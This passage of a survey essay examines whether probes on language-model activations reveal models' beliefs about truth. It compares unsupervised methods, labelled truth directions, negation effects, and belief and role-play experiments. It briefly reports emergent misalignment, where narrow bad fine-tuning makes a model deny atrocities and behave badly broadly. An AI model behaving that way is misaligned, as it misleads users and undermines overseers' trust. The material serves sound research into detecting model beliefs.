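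Where the analyst measures also affects how prominent truth is. Schouten and Bloem compared two neighbouring tokens, the answer and the full stop after it, and ranked directions by how much the paired differences varied along them.

| Dataset | Top direction, answer token | Top direction, full stop | Most accurate direction, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 99% | 51% | Second, 97% |
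| Comparisons | 100% | 56% | Fourth, 94% |
| Product reviews | 94% | 53% | Second, 92% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 87% | First, 87% |

On three of these datasets, when the measurement moves by one token, the top direction barely separates true from false, but another direction still does. Without labels, a researcher wouldn't know to use the second direction for cities and the fourth for comparisons.

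Burns has also argued that a network probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency rules. Stricter rules might exclude some of them, since real people often contradict themselves, but they can't exclude a character who is consistently wrong.

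### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues propose *cluster normalisation*, which removes distracting features before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the difference between the true and the false text. They then use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, and normalise each group separately. If one group contains the "Banana" prompts and the other the "Shed" prompts, the average differences are $D+E$ and $D-E$, and subtracting each from the differences in its own group leaves only $T$.

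On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's opinion. It raised the accuracy of the top principal component from 51% to 81% with random words, but only from 68% to 69% with Alice's opinion. It made almost no difference to the gaps between prompts on CommonClaim, and another model, Phi-2, did worse with it when the prompt included Alice's opinion.

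Cluster normalisation also adds choices. Laurito and colleagues had to pick a clustering algorithm, a distance measure and a minimum group size (five pairs), and they chose to normalise the test data in the old way. If a different grouping removes a different feature, the same activations may lead to a different belief attribution. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on maths problems where the prompt included a professor's opinion, and found no appreciable improvement (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026).

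Schouten and Bloem's own method removes the dependence on the seed. It finds the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$-\sum_i (v^{\top}\tilde\phi(x_i^+))(v^{\top}\tilde\phi(x_i^-)),$$

which is large when paired activations lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. This problem has an exact solution, so there is no random starting point. On one dataset, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 seeds, while the new method always gives 82%. But this formula measures consistency as a difference between variances, and a version that uses their ratio gives 73%. The analyst still has to choose between them.

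The method also ranks all the other directions, which can reveal that a dataset contains several competing features. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the top direction was no better than chance at finding the right answer. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores and found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction identified the right answer with 70% accuracy. But they had to interpret the examples and check the labels to learn what each direction tracked.

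*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS and still treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS requires someone to construct data with clear positive and negative cases.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to increase the score

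$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I.$$

The sum is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others. $I$ counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I$. The resulting labels were as useful as the correct ones for training a model, both on TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to maths problems.

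The arbitrary-feature argument applies to part of this method too. When the task is to compare two texts, the consistency rule is that A and B can't each be better than the other. Always preferring the longer text satisfies this rule, and so does always preferring the worse one. So the first term has to single out the intended concept, and it favours whatever pattern the model most easily recognises. To demonstrate this limit, Wen and colleagues tested their method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing.

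Canavan and colleagues tested several unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1, including CCS and a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute. In the maths experiment, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a professor's opinion, which was right only half the time. For most methods, adding unusual punctuation to one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense changed it by less than 2. So the methods are robust to some irrelevant features, but apparently not to the most prominent ones.

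Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give these intermediate scores, but the unsupervised methods gave them scores about as extreme as those for the maths. Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues also used real political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. This may be partly because a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't know whether many of the statements are accurate. They could detect the error only because they had labels for both features, but the method is meant for questions where nobody has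 labels.

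## Truth directions found with labelled statements

Labels help with one difficulty of the unsupervised methods, which is that a probe may detect "Banana" or Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Such a probe fits the labels badly, so training moves it to a different direction. But labels can only rule out a feature that differs from truth somewhere in the training data, and researchers can only label statements they know to be true or false.

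### Fitting a direction and scoring a statement

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fit their probes in a standard way. They run each labelled statement through the model and record the activations $h$ at its final full stop in one layer. They subtract $\mu$, the average activation of the training statements, and choose the vector $w$ for which

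$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

comes closest to the labels. As before, $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ is the truth direction. To score a new statement, they record its activations at the same place, subtract the same $\mu$ and take the dot product with $w$. A dot product of 1.5 gives 0.82, so the statement counts as true, while −1.5 gives 0.18.

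Some studies report accuracy, the share of statements that the probe scores on the correct side of 0.5. Others report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so the probe separates the two perfectly but with its sign reversed. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so a probe can have a high AUROC and poor accuracy.

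### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, for the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on six subjects, tested them on a seventh, and measured at the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers. The drop in accuracy described earlier was steepest for probes trained only on the affirmative datasets. These probes correctly classified just 37–41% of negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If they had ranked every true statement above every false one, even a badly placed cut-off would have left accuracy at about 50% or higher, because about half of the statements were true. They must therefore have ranked many false statements above true ones.

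Levinstein and Herrmann next trained probes on all seven subjects plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had found a property that merely coincides with truth on the training data, such as being true and containing no negation.

The second result is less damaging than it looks, because negations made up only roughly 3% of the training data. The rest was about 16,000 statements from the seven affirmative datasets, so a probe could fit almost everything while misclassifying the negations. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that some rival property will always coincide with truth on the statements researchers can label reliably.

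### What a probe reads at layer 7

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model. On simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", AUROC was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

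They explain this with two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described earlier. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The average activation is then roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement contains "not".

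For statements about cities, the product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So $t_P$ marks whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the statement is negated. In Othello-GPT, a disc's colour was likewise the product of its owner and the player to move.

The formula also shows when a probe will reverse. Among affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is $2(t_G + t_P)$. Among negated statements, it is $2(t_G - t_P)$. A probe that points along the first difference separates true from false negations by an amount proportional to

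$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

It therefore classifies negated statements backwards where $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and correctly where $t_G is longer. This is exact only for a probe that uses the difference between averages, but other linear probes should behave similarly. Poulis and colleagues found that $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth at layer 7, and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$.

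At layer 7, then, "the model represents Paris and France as belonging together" is a better attribution than "the model believes that Paris is in France". A researcher who used only affirmative statements would find near-perfect scores at both layer 7 and layer 20, and couldn't tell the two attributions apart.

Many researchers choose the layer where the distance between the average true and average false activations is largest relative to the spread within each class. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies two dimensions. On the newer evidence, those two dimensions describe a stage in the network's processing, and a researcher who had picked layer 7 or layer 20 would have described the same model differently.

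### Counting, arithmetic and the word "Answer"

The same study includes statements that take several steps to check. The table shows how much of the variation in layer 25 activations lies along the truth direction fitted to each kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | Variation along its truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | 13.6% |
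| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | 1.1% |
| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | 1.0% |
| Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | 0.5% |

Probes for single sums still separated true from false well at this layer, so a small share needn't mean a poor probe. Probes for longer sums did worse. On statements that involve counting over five cities, a probe trained on the same kind of statement reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The model can check two cities separately without keeping a count. The drop appeared as soon as the list had three cities.

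Poulis and colleagues infer from the 0.82 that the model's activations contain the answer, and argue that the model must therefore be able to do the counting task. But they didn't look at the model's own answers, and they acknowledge that their probes may detect something correlated with the label. If the model can't count the cities, it has no correct belief for a probe to find, and the low score isn't evidence against the truth direction. Statements in the harder tasks are also longer, which could itself make a probe perform worse.

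At layer 25, probes trained on single sums separated true from false factual statements, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and", with an average AUROC of 0.96. This result is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. A shared feature that tracks correctness can explain it, but a matching feature like $t_P$ can't easily do so, because a sum contains no city and country that belong together.

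A second version of the prompt put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple factual statements, the truth direction fitted to this version was nearly perpendicular to the original one through much of the network. The probe trained on single sums now separated true from false factual statements perfectly, and the one trained on sums with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96. The probe trained on sums with three operations did not improve in the same way, and with this prompt it did poorly even on other sums with three operations.

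Poulis and colleagues attribute the change to the instruction to judge correctness, but their control experiments point mostly to the word "Answer". When they kept the question and removed that word, the new direction was closely aligned with the original. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Keeping "Answer:" but replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." also changed the direction, although less. Perhaps the activations after "Answer:" mostly concern the word the model is about to output. A probe fitted there may detect a coming "yes" or "true" rather than a judgement the model would have made while only reading.

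Probes with perpendicular directions can still give the same verdicts. If the researcher fits a new probe for each prompt, both probes classify simple facts well, so the attribution "the model represents this statement as true" survives the change. But the old probe often fails with the new prompt, and its scores dropped sharply in some layers. This is an inconvenience for a researcher with labels, who can refit the probe, but a serious problem for the intended use, which is to fit a probe on easy statements and apply it where nobody knows the answer.

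Truth directions are also sensitive to context. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* when they studied where in a model a probe's output depends on related sentences before the statement. A relevant premise ought to change a judgement, so this sensitivity counts against a probe only if the premise is irrelevant to the statement.

### Older and newer models, simple and complex probes

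Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disagree with "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" about why probes failed on negations. They think the fault lay in the model rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe (logistic regression, a support vector machine, difference in means and a small neural network) on affirmative statements about six topics, and tested them on the corresponding negations.

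| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their chat or instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that simple probes are good enough to find it.

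However, they count any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so 0.51 would pass. Even so, the probes for Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. If the model's activations carried no information about the truth of negated statements, scores would scatter around 0.5 and about three topics should pass by chance. The six failures therefore suggest that the probes were systematically reversed, as in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

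Their choice of layer may then explain part of the trend. They selected layers with the variance ratio, which gave layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found $t_P$ and $t_G$ equally strong at about that layer in the instruct version, and a probe a few layers later might have passed on all six topics. Poulis and colleagues' results for their smallest model, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, also support this explanation. In its later layers, probes carried over well between affirmative, negated and joined statements about cities. So a model needn't be large to have a consistent truth direction for simple facts, although Gemma 2 is newer than Llama 2 and the test covered only one topic.

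The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann measured near the end of LLaMA 30b and still found partial reversal. Nobody in this exchange has run the simpler probes at every layer of that model. The two papers give different causes for the failure, but their tests used different networks.

As a baseline, Bao and colleagues also trained all four probes on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, using statements about classes of animals. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model. The probes therefore detect something the model learned in training, but it may not be truth. A model also learns which names belong together and which sentences people commonly write, and the probes could be detecting either of these.

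### A probe with three answers

One of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's main objections to two-label probes was that they must label every sentence true or false, even one about an invented town. Their own probe, sAwMIL, adds a third label, "neither", and doesn't assume that the signal is at the last token.

The researcher trains the "is-true" detector in three stages. First, they treat each statement as a bag of tokens, where a bag labelled "true" should contain at least one token with the signal and the other bags none, and use a support vector machine to find a direction that fits this description. Second, they label the highest-scoring tokens in "true" bags as "true", provided those tokens come from the part of the sentence that settles its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies. Third, they train an ordinary support vector machine on these individually labelled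 tokens. The researcher trains an "is-false" and an "is-neither" detector in the same way and converts the three scores into probabilities.

A further step, conformal prediction, uses held-out examples to turn the scores into a set of possible labels. The set contains the right label with at least the probability the researcher chose in advance. The classification is treated as confident if the set has one label and undecided if it has several.

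sAwMIL classified statements better than the two-label probes across 16 models and three subjects (locations of cities, uses of medicines and definitions of words). It also carried over better to subjects it hadn't been trained on. The two-label probes often labelled invented statements true or false with high confidence, even though Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had used conformal prediction to let them output "neither". When the researchers asked the models directly, the answers leaned heavily towards one option.

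This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' view that simple probes are sufficient, because they used their probes only to separate true from false. The comparison also favours sAwMIL somewhat, since it was trained on invented statements, unlike the two-label probes. And because every "neither" statement contains made-up names, the third detector may have learned to recognise unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say the invented statements need further validation and future work could explore more natural examples.

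They also report that truth and falsehood aren't opposites in the models, because the is-true and is-false directions don't point in exactly opposite ways. But adding a third class can produce this result by itself. Suppose true statements sit at $(1, 0)$ on average, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and invented ones at $(0, k)$, so that truth and falsehood are perfect opposites on one axis. If the classes are equally large and each detector points from the average of the other two classes to its own, the directions are

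$$d_{\text{true}} = (1.5,\, -k/2), \qquad d_{\text{false}} = (-1.5,\, -k/2),$$

and the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{k^2 - 9}{k^2 + 9}.$$

At $k = 0$ this is −1, so the directions are exactly opposed. At $k = 3$ it is 0, so they are perpendicular, although the true and false statements have not changed. Support vector machines would give different numbers, but both detectors would still have to point away from the third class. The angle therefore depends as much on which classes the analyst included as on how the network represents falsehood.

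To test whether the models use the directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut statements off before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations forwards or backwards along a direction. They measured how much this changed the probability of the correct ending compared with a random ending of the same length. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL's direction, 0.41 for a probe based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions, and 0.16 for the difference between averages. The measure ignores the sign of the change, so a direction that made the correct ending less likely would score just as well. The probe based on Bürger and colleagues' directions had nearly as large an effect as sAwMIL's but classified statements much less reliably, so a direction can influence what a model writes without being a reliable indicator of what is true.

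### Relabelling fiction and nonsense

In the study of Bikini Bottom and Norminsk described earlier, retraining a probe on relabelled statements caused very few true city statements to lose their label. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) report a larger effect from a similar test, P-StaT ("Perturbation Stability of Truth"), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They train a probe, sAwMIL, to separate true statements from everything else. As in the earlier study, they then relabel either the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrain the probe, and count the originally true statements that it no longer classifies as true.

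They repeated this with a mean-difference probe, which uses only the averages of the two classes. In a third arm, as before, they put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of the question instead of retraining a probe. Each figure below is the percentage of all true test statements that stopped counting as true, pooled over 16 models.

| What changed | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
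| sAwMIL, invented statements relabelled | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| sAwMIL, fictional statements relabelled | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Mean difference, invented statements relabelled | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean difference, fictional statements relabelled | 23.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| Prompt, invented statements added | 36.3 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| Prompt, fictional statements added | 26.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 |

Dies and colleagues emphasise that invented statements cause more retractions than fictional ones, both with sAwMIL and with prompts. They conclude that beliefs are less stable when the content is unfamiliar to the model. With the mean-difference probe, however, fictional statements cause more retractions than invented ones for all three subjects.

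The geometry helps explain this reversal. In 14 of the 16 models, fictional statements lie well apart from real ones, while invented statements lie close to the real ones. Moving a distant group into the "true" class greatly shifts that class's average, and with it the mean-difference direction. When Dies and colleagues relabelled only the statements that are correct within their fiction, the mean-difference probe retracted at most 4.2%, presumably because the remaining fictional statements shifted the other class's average in the same direction. A support vector machine depends mainly on the examples near the boundary. It can accommodate a distant group with little change to the boundary, but the boundary has to move when statements that lie among the real ones change class.

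Dies and colleagues attribute the mean-difference result to the probe's sensitivity rather than to instability in the models. They are right, but the same applies to the 32.7%, since neither result involves any change in the network. The claim that relabelling invented content causes the most disturbance to truth probes holds for only one of the two probes, so on this point two analyses of the same models conflict.

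The 32.7% also depends on how many statements were relabelled. The word dataset contains 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class was invented. In the city dataset, invented statements were a minority, with 1,752 against 2,768 true ones. The proportion of invented statements can't be the only cause, since it was lower in the medical dataset than in the city dataset, yet the medical dataset had more retractions. Another control used random vectors with the same statistics as real activations. Moving these into the "true" class caused 1.8% of the city truths to be retracted, almost as many as moving the invented statements did.

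The retraction rates also depend on the denominator, because some true statements didn't count as true at the start and so couldn't be retracted. Of the word definitions that the original sAwMIL probe classified as true, 47% lost that classification after relabelling. With prompts, the corresponding rates for invented statements are 59% for cities, 66% for medicines and 53% for words, so by this measure medicines replace cities as the least stable subject.

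The prompting arm can't show which probe is right, because it changes the network's input as well as the analyst's labels. It also lacks a control with 100 ordinary true statements before the question, so some of its retractions may come from the extra text alone.

### A favourable test of the four standards

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, with diverse data producing truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads.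 Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that language models can have beliefs as some standard philosophical theories define them.

The finding on uniformity looks like a contradiction of Poulis and colleagues, who stress how poorly truth directions travel. But they trained each probe on a single kind of statement. The formula for negations shows how narrow and broad probes can give different results on one network. Affirmative statements alone lead to the direction $t_G + t_P$. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average of the two differences is

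$$\tfrac12\big[(t_G + t_P) + (t_G - t_P)\big] = t_G,$$

and the part that caused the reversal cancels. The broad probe isn't just another defensible setting here. It uses evidence that the narrow one lacks, and its verdict deserves more weight. The diversity of the training data can't create a common direction where the network has none, at least if the researcher tests on statements the probe hasn't seen. Whether broad training would also rescue the counting tasks is unknown.

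Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor who makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. The forecasts are derived from what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. Steering helps to avoid mistaking such extracted information for belief, since it tests whether the model's output depends on the direction the probe has found, but it doesn't show that the direction stands for truth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushing the activations along $t_P$ might well make "France" a likelier continuation of "The city of Paris is in" whether $t_P$ stands for truth or for a match between city and country. To tell these apart, one would have to steer negated sentences as well, where more truth and a closer match should have opposite effects on the output.

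## Tests in which the experimenter sets the belief

A researcher can confirm on a map that Paris is in France, but has to assume that the network learned this. Some researchers avoid the assumption by specifying the belief themselves. They write a story that determines what a character believes, tell a model to play a historical figure, or train it on documents that repeat an invented claim. The belief can then be false, and the researchers can compare several instruments on a case where they know the intended result.

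An experimenter who tries to set a model's belief knows every word of the story, prompt or training data, but has no independent evidence that a belief resulted. If the model's answers indicate one belief and a probe indicates another, the design doesn't settle which to trust.

### What Noor believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM, a set of questions that test whether a model can work out what other people believe. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher to the end of each version and labelled the statement twice.

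| Version | Statement | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They ran these texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained a linear probe on each attention head at the last token. The probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story. Most probes predicted whether Noor believed it no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

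This is harder than it looks. Let $w$ be $+1$ if the statement is true in the story and $-1$ if it is false, and let $s$ be $+1$ if Noor saw the swap and $-1$ if she didn't. Then Noor's belief is

$$p = w \cdot s,$$

the same kind of product that defeated linear black/white probes on Othello-GPT. A linear rule that uses only $w$ and $s$ can get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that these heads carry at least part of the combination. Zhu and colleagues treat the "true in the story" label as the model's own belief, but it only marks what the story makes true. A model can keep track of that without believing that Noor exists.

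To test whether the model uses these activations, Zhu and colleagues pushed the most informative heads along the direction for "Noor believes it, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy about characters' beliefs rose from 33% to 66% when the characters had missed the change, and fell from 95% to 85% when they had seen it. The share of stories with both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, which can't result from a constant preference for one answer. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when characters had missed the change and fell from 73% to 63% when they had seen it. This result is less convincing because the share with both right only rose from 37% to 38%, so the push may have just made the model favour the outdated answer. Pushing Mistral along the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, although a probe could read the belief along that direction.

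*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, and probed the residual stream instead of single heads. Probes identified what was true in the story with 95% accuracy even in a model with 70 million parameters. For characters' beliefs, accuracy was around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B.

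They then varied the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect what the character ends up believing. Accuracy on characters' beliefs generally fell when they put ten random tokens before the statement, added an irrelevant statement from another story, or specified that the statement was about the end of the story. It rose when they spelled out what the character had believed at the start. Accuracy on truth in the story stayed at about 95% or higher throughout, so the irrelevant text can't have made the activations unreadable in general. The attribution "the model represents what Noor believes" is therefore less robust to changes in the prompt than "the model represents what is in the pitcher".

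Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on randomly permuted labels, and these probes performed at chance. This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's control task, which a probe can solve by memorising words. If the permutation shuffled the labels of individual examples, no probe could predict them for new stories, however much it could memorise. A more informative control gave probes only a limited number of principal components. They kept most of their accuracy, so their success didn't depend on having thousands of coefficients.

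Steering results also depend on the method. Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly for 47% of stories without steering and 59% with Zhu and colleagues' method. The figure rose to 91% when Bortoletto and colleagues added the average difference between activations for positive and negative completions. A researcher who had tried only the earlier method could have concluded that this network makes little use of belief representations.

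### One slot for two colours

A successful probe for Noor's belief suggests that the network stores "oat milk" with a tag meaning "this is what Noor believes". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested this using short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They consider an alternative in which the network stores the colours without a tag that affects its answer, and a separate mechanism selects one of them when a question arrives.

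In one experiment, researchers ran a model on two texts that mentioned different colours and copied a small part of the activations from one run into the other. They used an optimisation procedure to find the part that best switched the model's answer to the other text's colour, fitting it on questions about what Anna thinks. They then tested the same part on questions about the real colour. If it held Anna's belief in particular, copying it should have had little effect on those answers, but most of the effect remained. The same was true when they fitted the part on questions about the real colour and tested it on questions about what Anna thinks. The transfer was 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B.

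In other items, the text didn't state the belief, so the model had to infer it from what the character saw, as in the story about Noor. Parts fitted on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74–97% of their usual effect in models without instruction training.

The difference between belief and reality appeared at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues took activations from a text about somebody's belief concerning another object, in a third colour, and copied a small part of them into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then always gave the colour Anna believed the object to be, never the third colour, so the copied part had selected a perspective without transferring a colour. A different part selected reality. Deleting the belief-selecting part from an ordinary run of OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on belief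 questions from 96% to 0%, while deleting a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

Yet in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause. The activations there contain this information, but the part of them that controls which colour the model outputs doesn't depend on it. A researcher with only this probe might well have concluded that the network separates belief from reality at that word. A successful belief probe thus shows that a perspective is readable at some position, but not that the network distinguishes the perspectives there when it answers.

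The tag may still matter, because the mechanism that picks blue instead of red has to find the colour in Anna's clause and could use the tag to do so. Steele and colleagues did not trace how attention finds the colour. They also place the colour swap at "the answer token" in one passage and at the "value token" in others. If the swap took place after the model had already selected a colour, we would expect the slot to no longer distinguish belief from reality. However, the result held at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through a 7B model. The texts also came from a small set of templates.

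If this account is right, it may explain why characters' beliefs were so sensitive to the prompt. Without a cue such as "Anna thinks", the models in this study mostly answered with the real colour. Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues also gave their models a bare statement after each story, with nothing to indicate whose view mattered. If a network selects a perspective only when the prompt includes such a cue, it would mostly compare the statement with reality, and a probe for the character's belief would have to rely on weaker traces of it.

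### Playing Darwin

In role-play, the prompt names a perspective and the model speaks from it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they prepared 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Because all the statements are false, truth alone can't explain a difference in how a model treats the two sets.

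Llama took on the character's identity in all its answers after a prompt describing the character. To see whether its internal truth scores had followed, the researchers used a linear truth probe and rescaled its score $s$ as

$$c = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}},$$

so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. The *lift* is the change in $c$ after an intervention. They also tested behaviour, by having the model assert a false claim and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In an example that Sturgeon and colleagues give, a model that had trained as Darwin asserts the aether theory, but when challenged confesses that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. It abandons the claim and stays in character.

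The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning on Llama. The first used 300 answers in the character's voice. The second, Open Character Training, added a written description of the character's worldview and the character's reflections on itself. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.

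| Fine-tuning | Lift of false claims | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting a model, or training it on answers in character, changes what it says but has little effect on what it represents as true, whereas emergent misalignment changes both. The contrast in the last row doesn't depend on retraining the probe after fine-tuning, since the original probe gave equal or larger lifts. But the rows also differ in subject matter. The characters' false beliefs are outdated science and similar errors, while the +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible. Those categories moved most, and neutral ones stayed near zero. The 56% covers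 all 13 categories. Elsewhere, the paper gives the +0.12 as a gap between two sets of statements at a different layer, so it may not be strictly comparable with the other lifts.

Another of their measures, which compares how far the raw probe scores of believed and rejected falsehoods fell during role-play, ranks the methods differently. Scores for believed falsehoods fell less, by a margin of 0.86 with prompting, 0.93 with training on answers in character and 0.56 with Open Character Training. With retrained probes and the rescaled score, the gap was 0.20 for Open Character Training and close to zero for training on answers in character. The retrained probe is easier to defend, because Open Character Training had turned the truth direction far from its original position. But an analyst who kept the original probe would have ranked the two training methods in the opposite order.

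The raw gap should also be compared with a better baseline than the model without a persona. When the researchers gave 32 biographical facts about a character to Llama, the gap was 0.88, but neutral encyclopedia facts in the same format produced a gap of 0.33 to 0.36, and facts about other characters produced 0.67. These figures are weak evidence, because they come from layer 30, where the truth probe could not separate true from false statements in chat format.

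Even "the model still represents the claim as false" is a little too strong. After training on in-character answers, the believed falsehoods had an average score of 0.43 on Llama. That was a rise of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe may be responding partly to how plausible a claim sounds. The scores and the behaviour agree to some extent, as models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. But the correlation between score and defence was only 0.21, too weak for either measure to replace the other.

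### Cakes at 450 degrees

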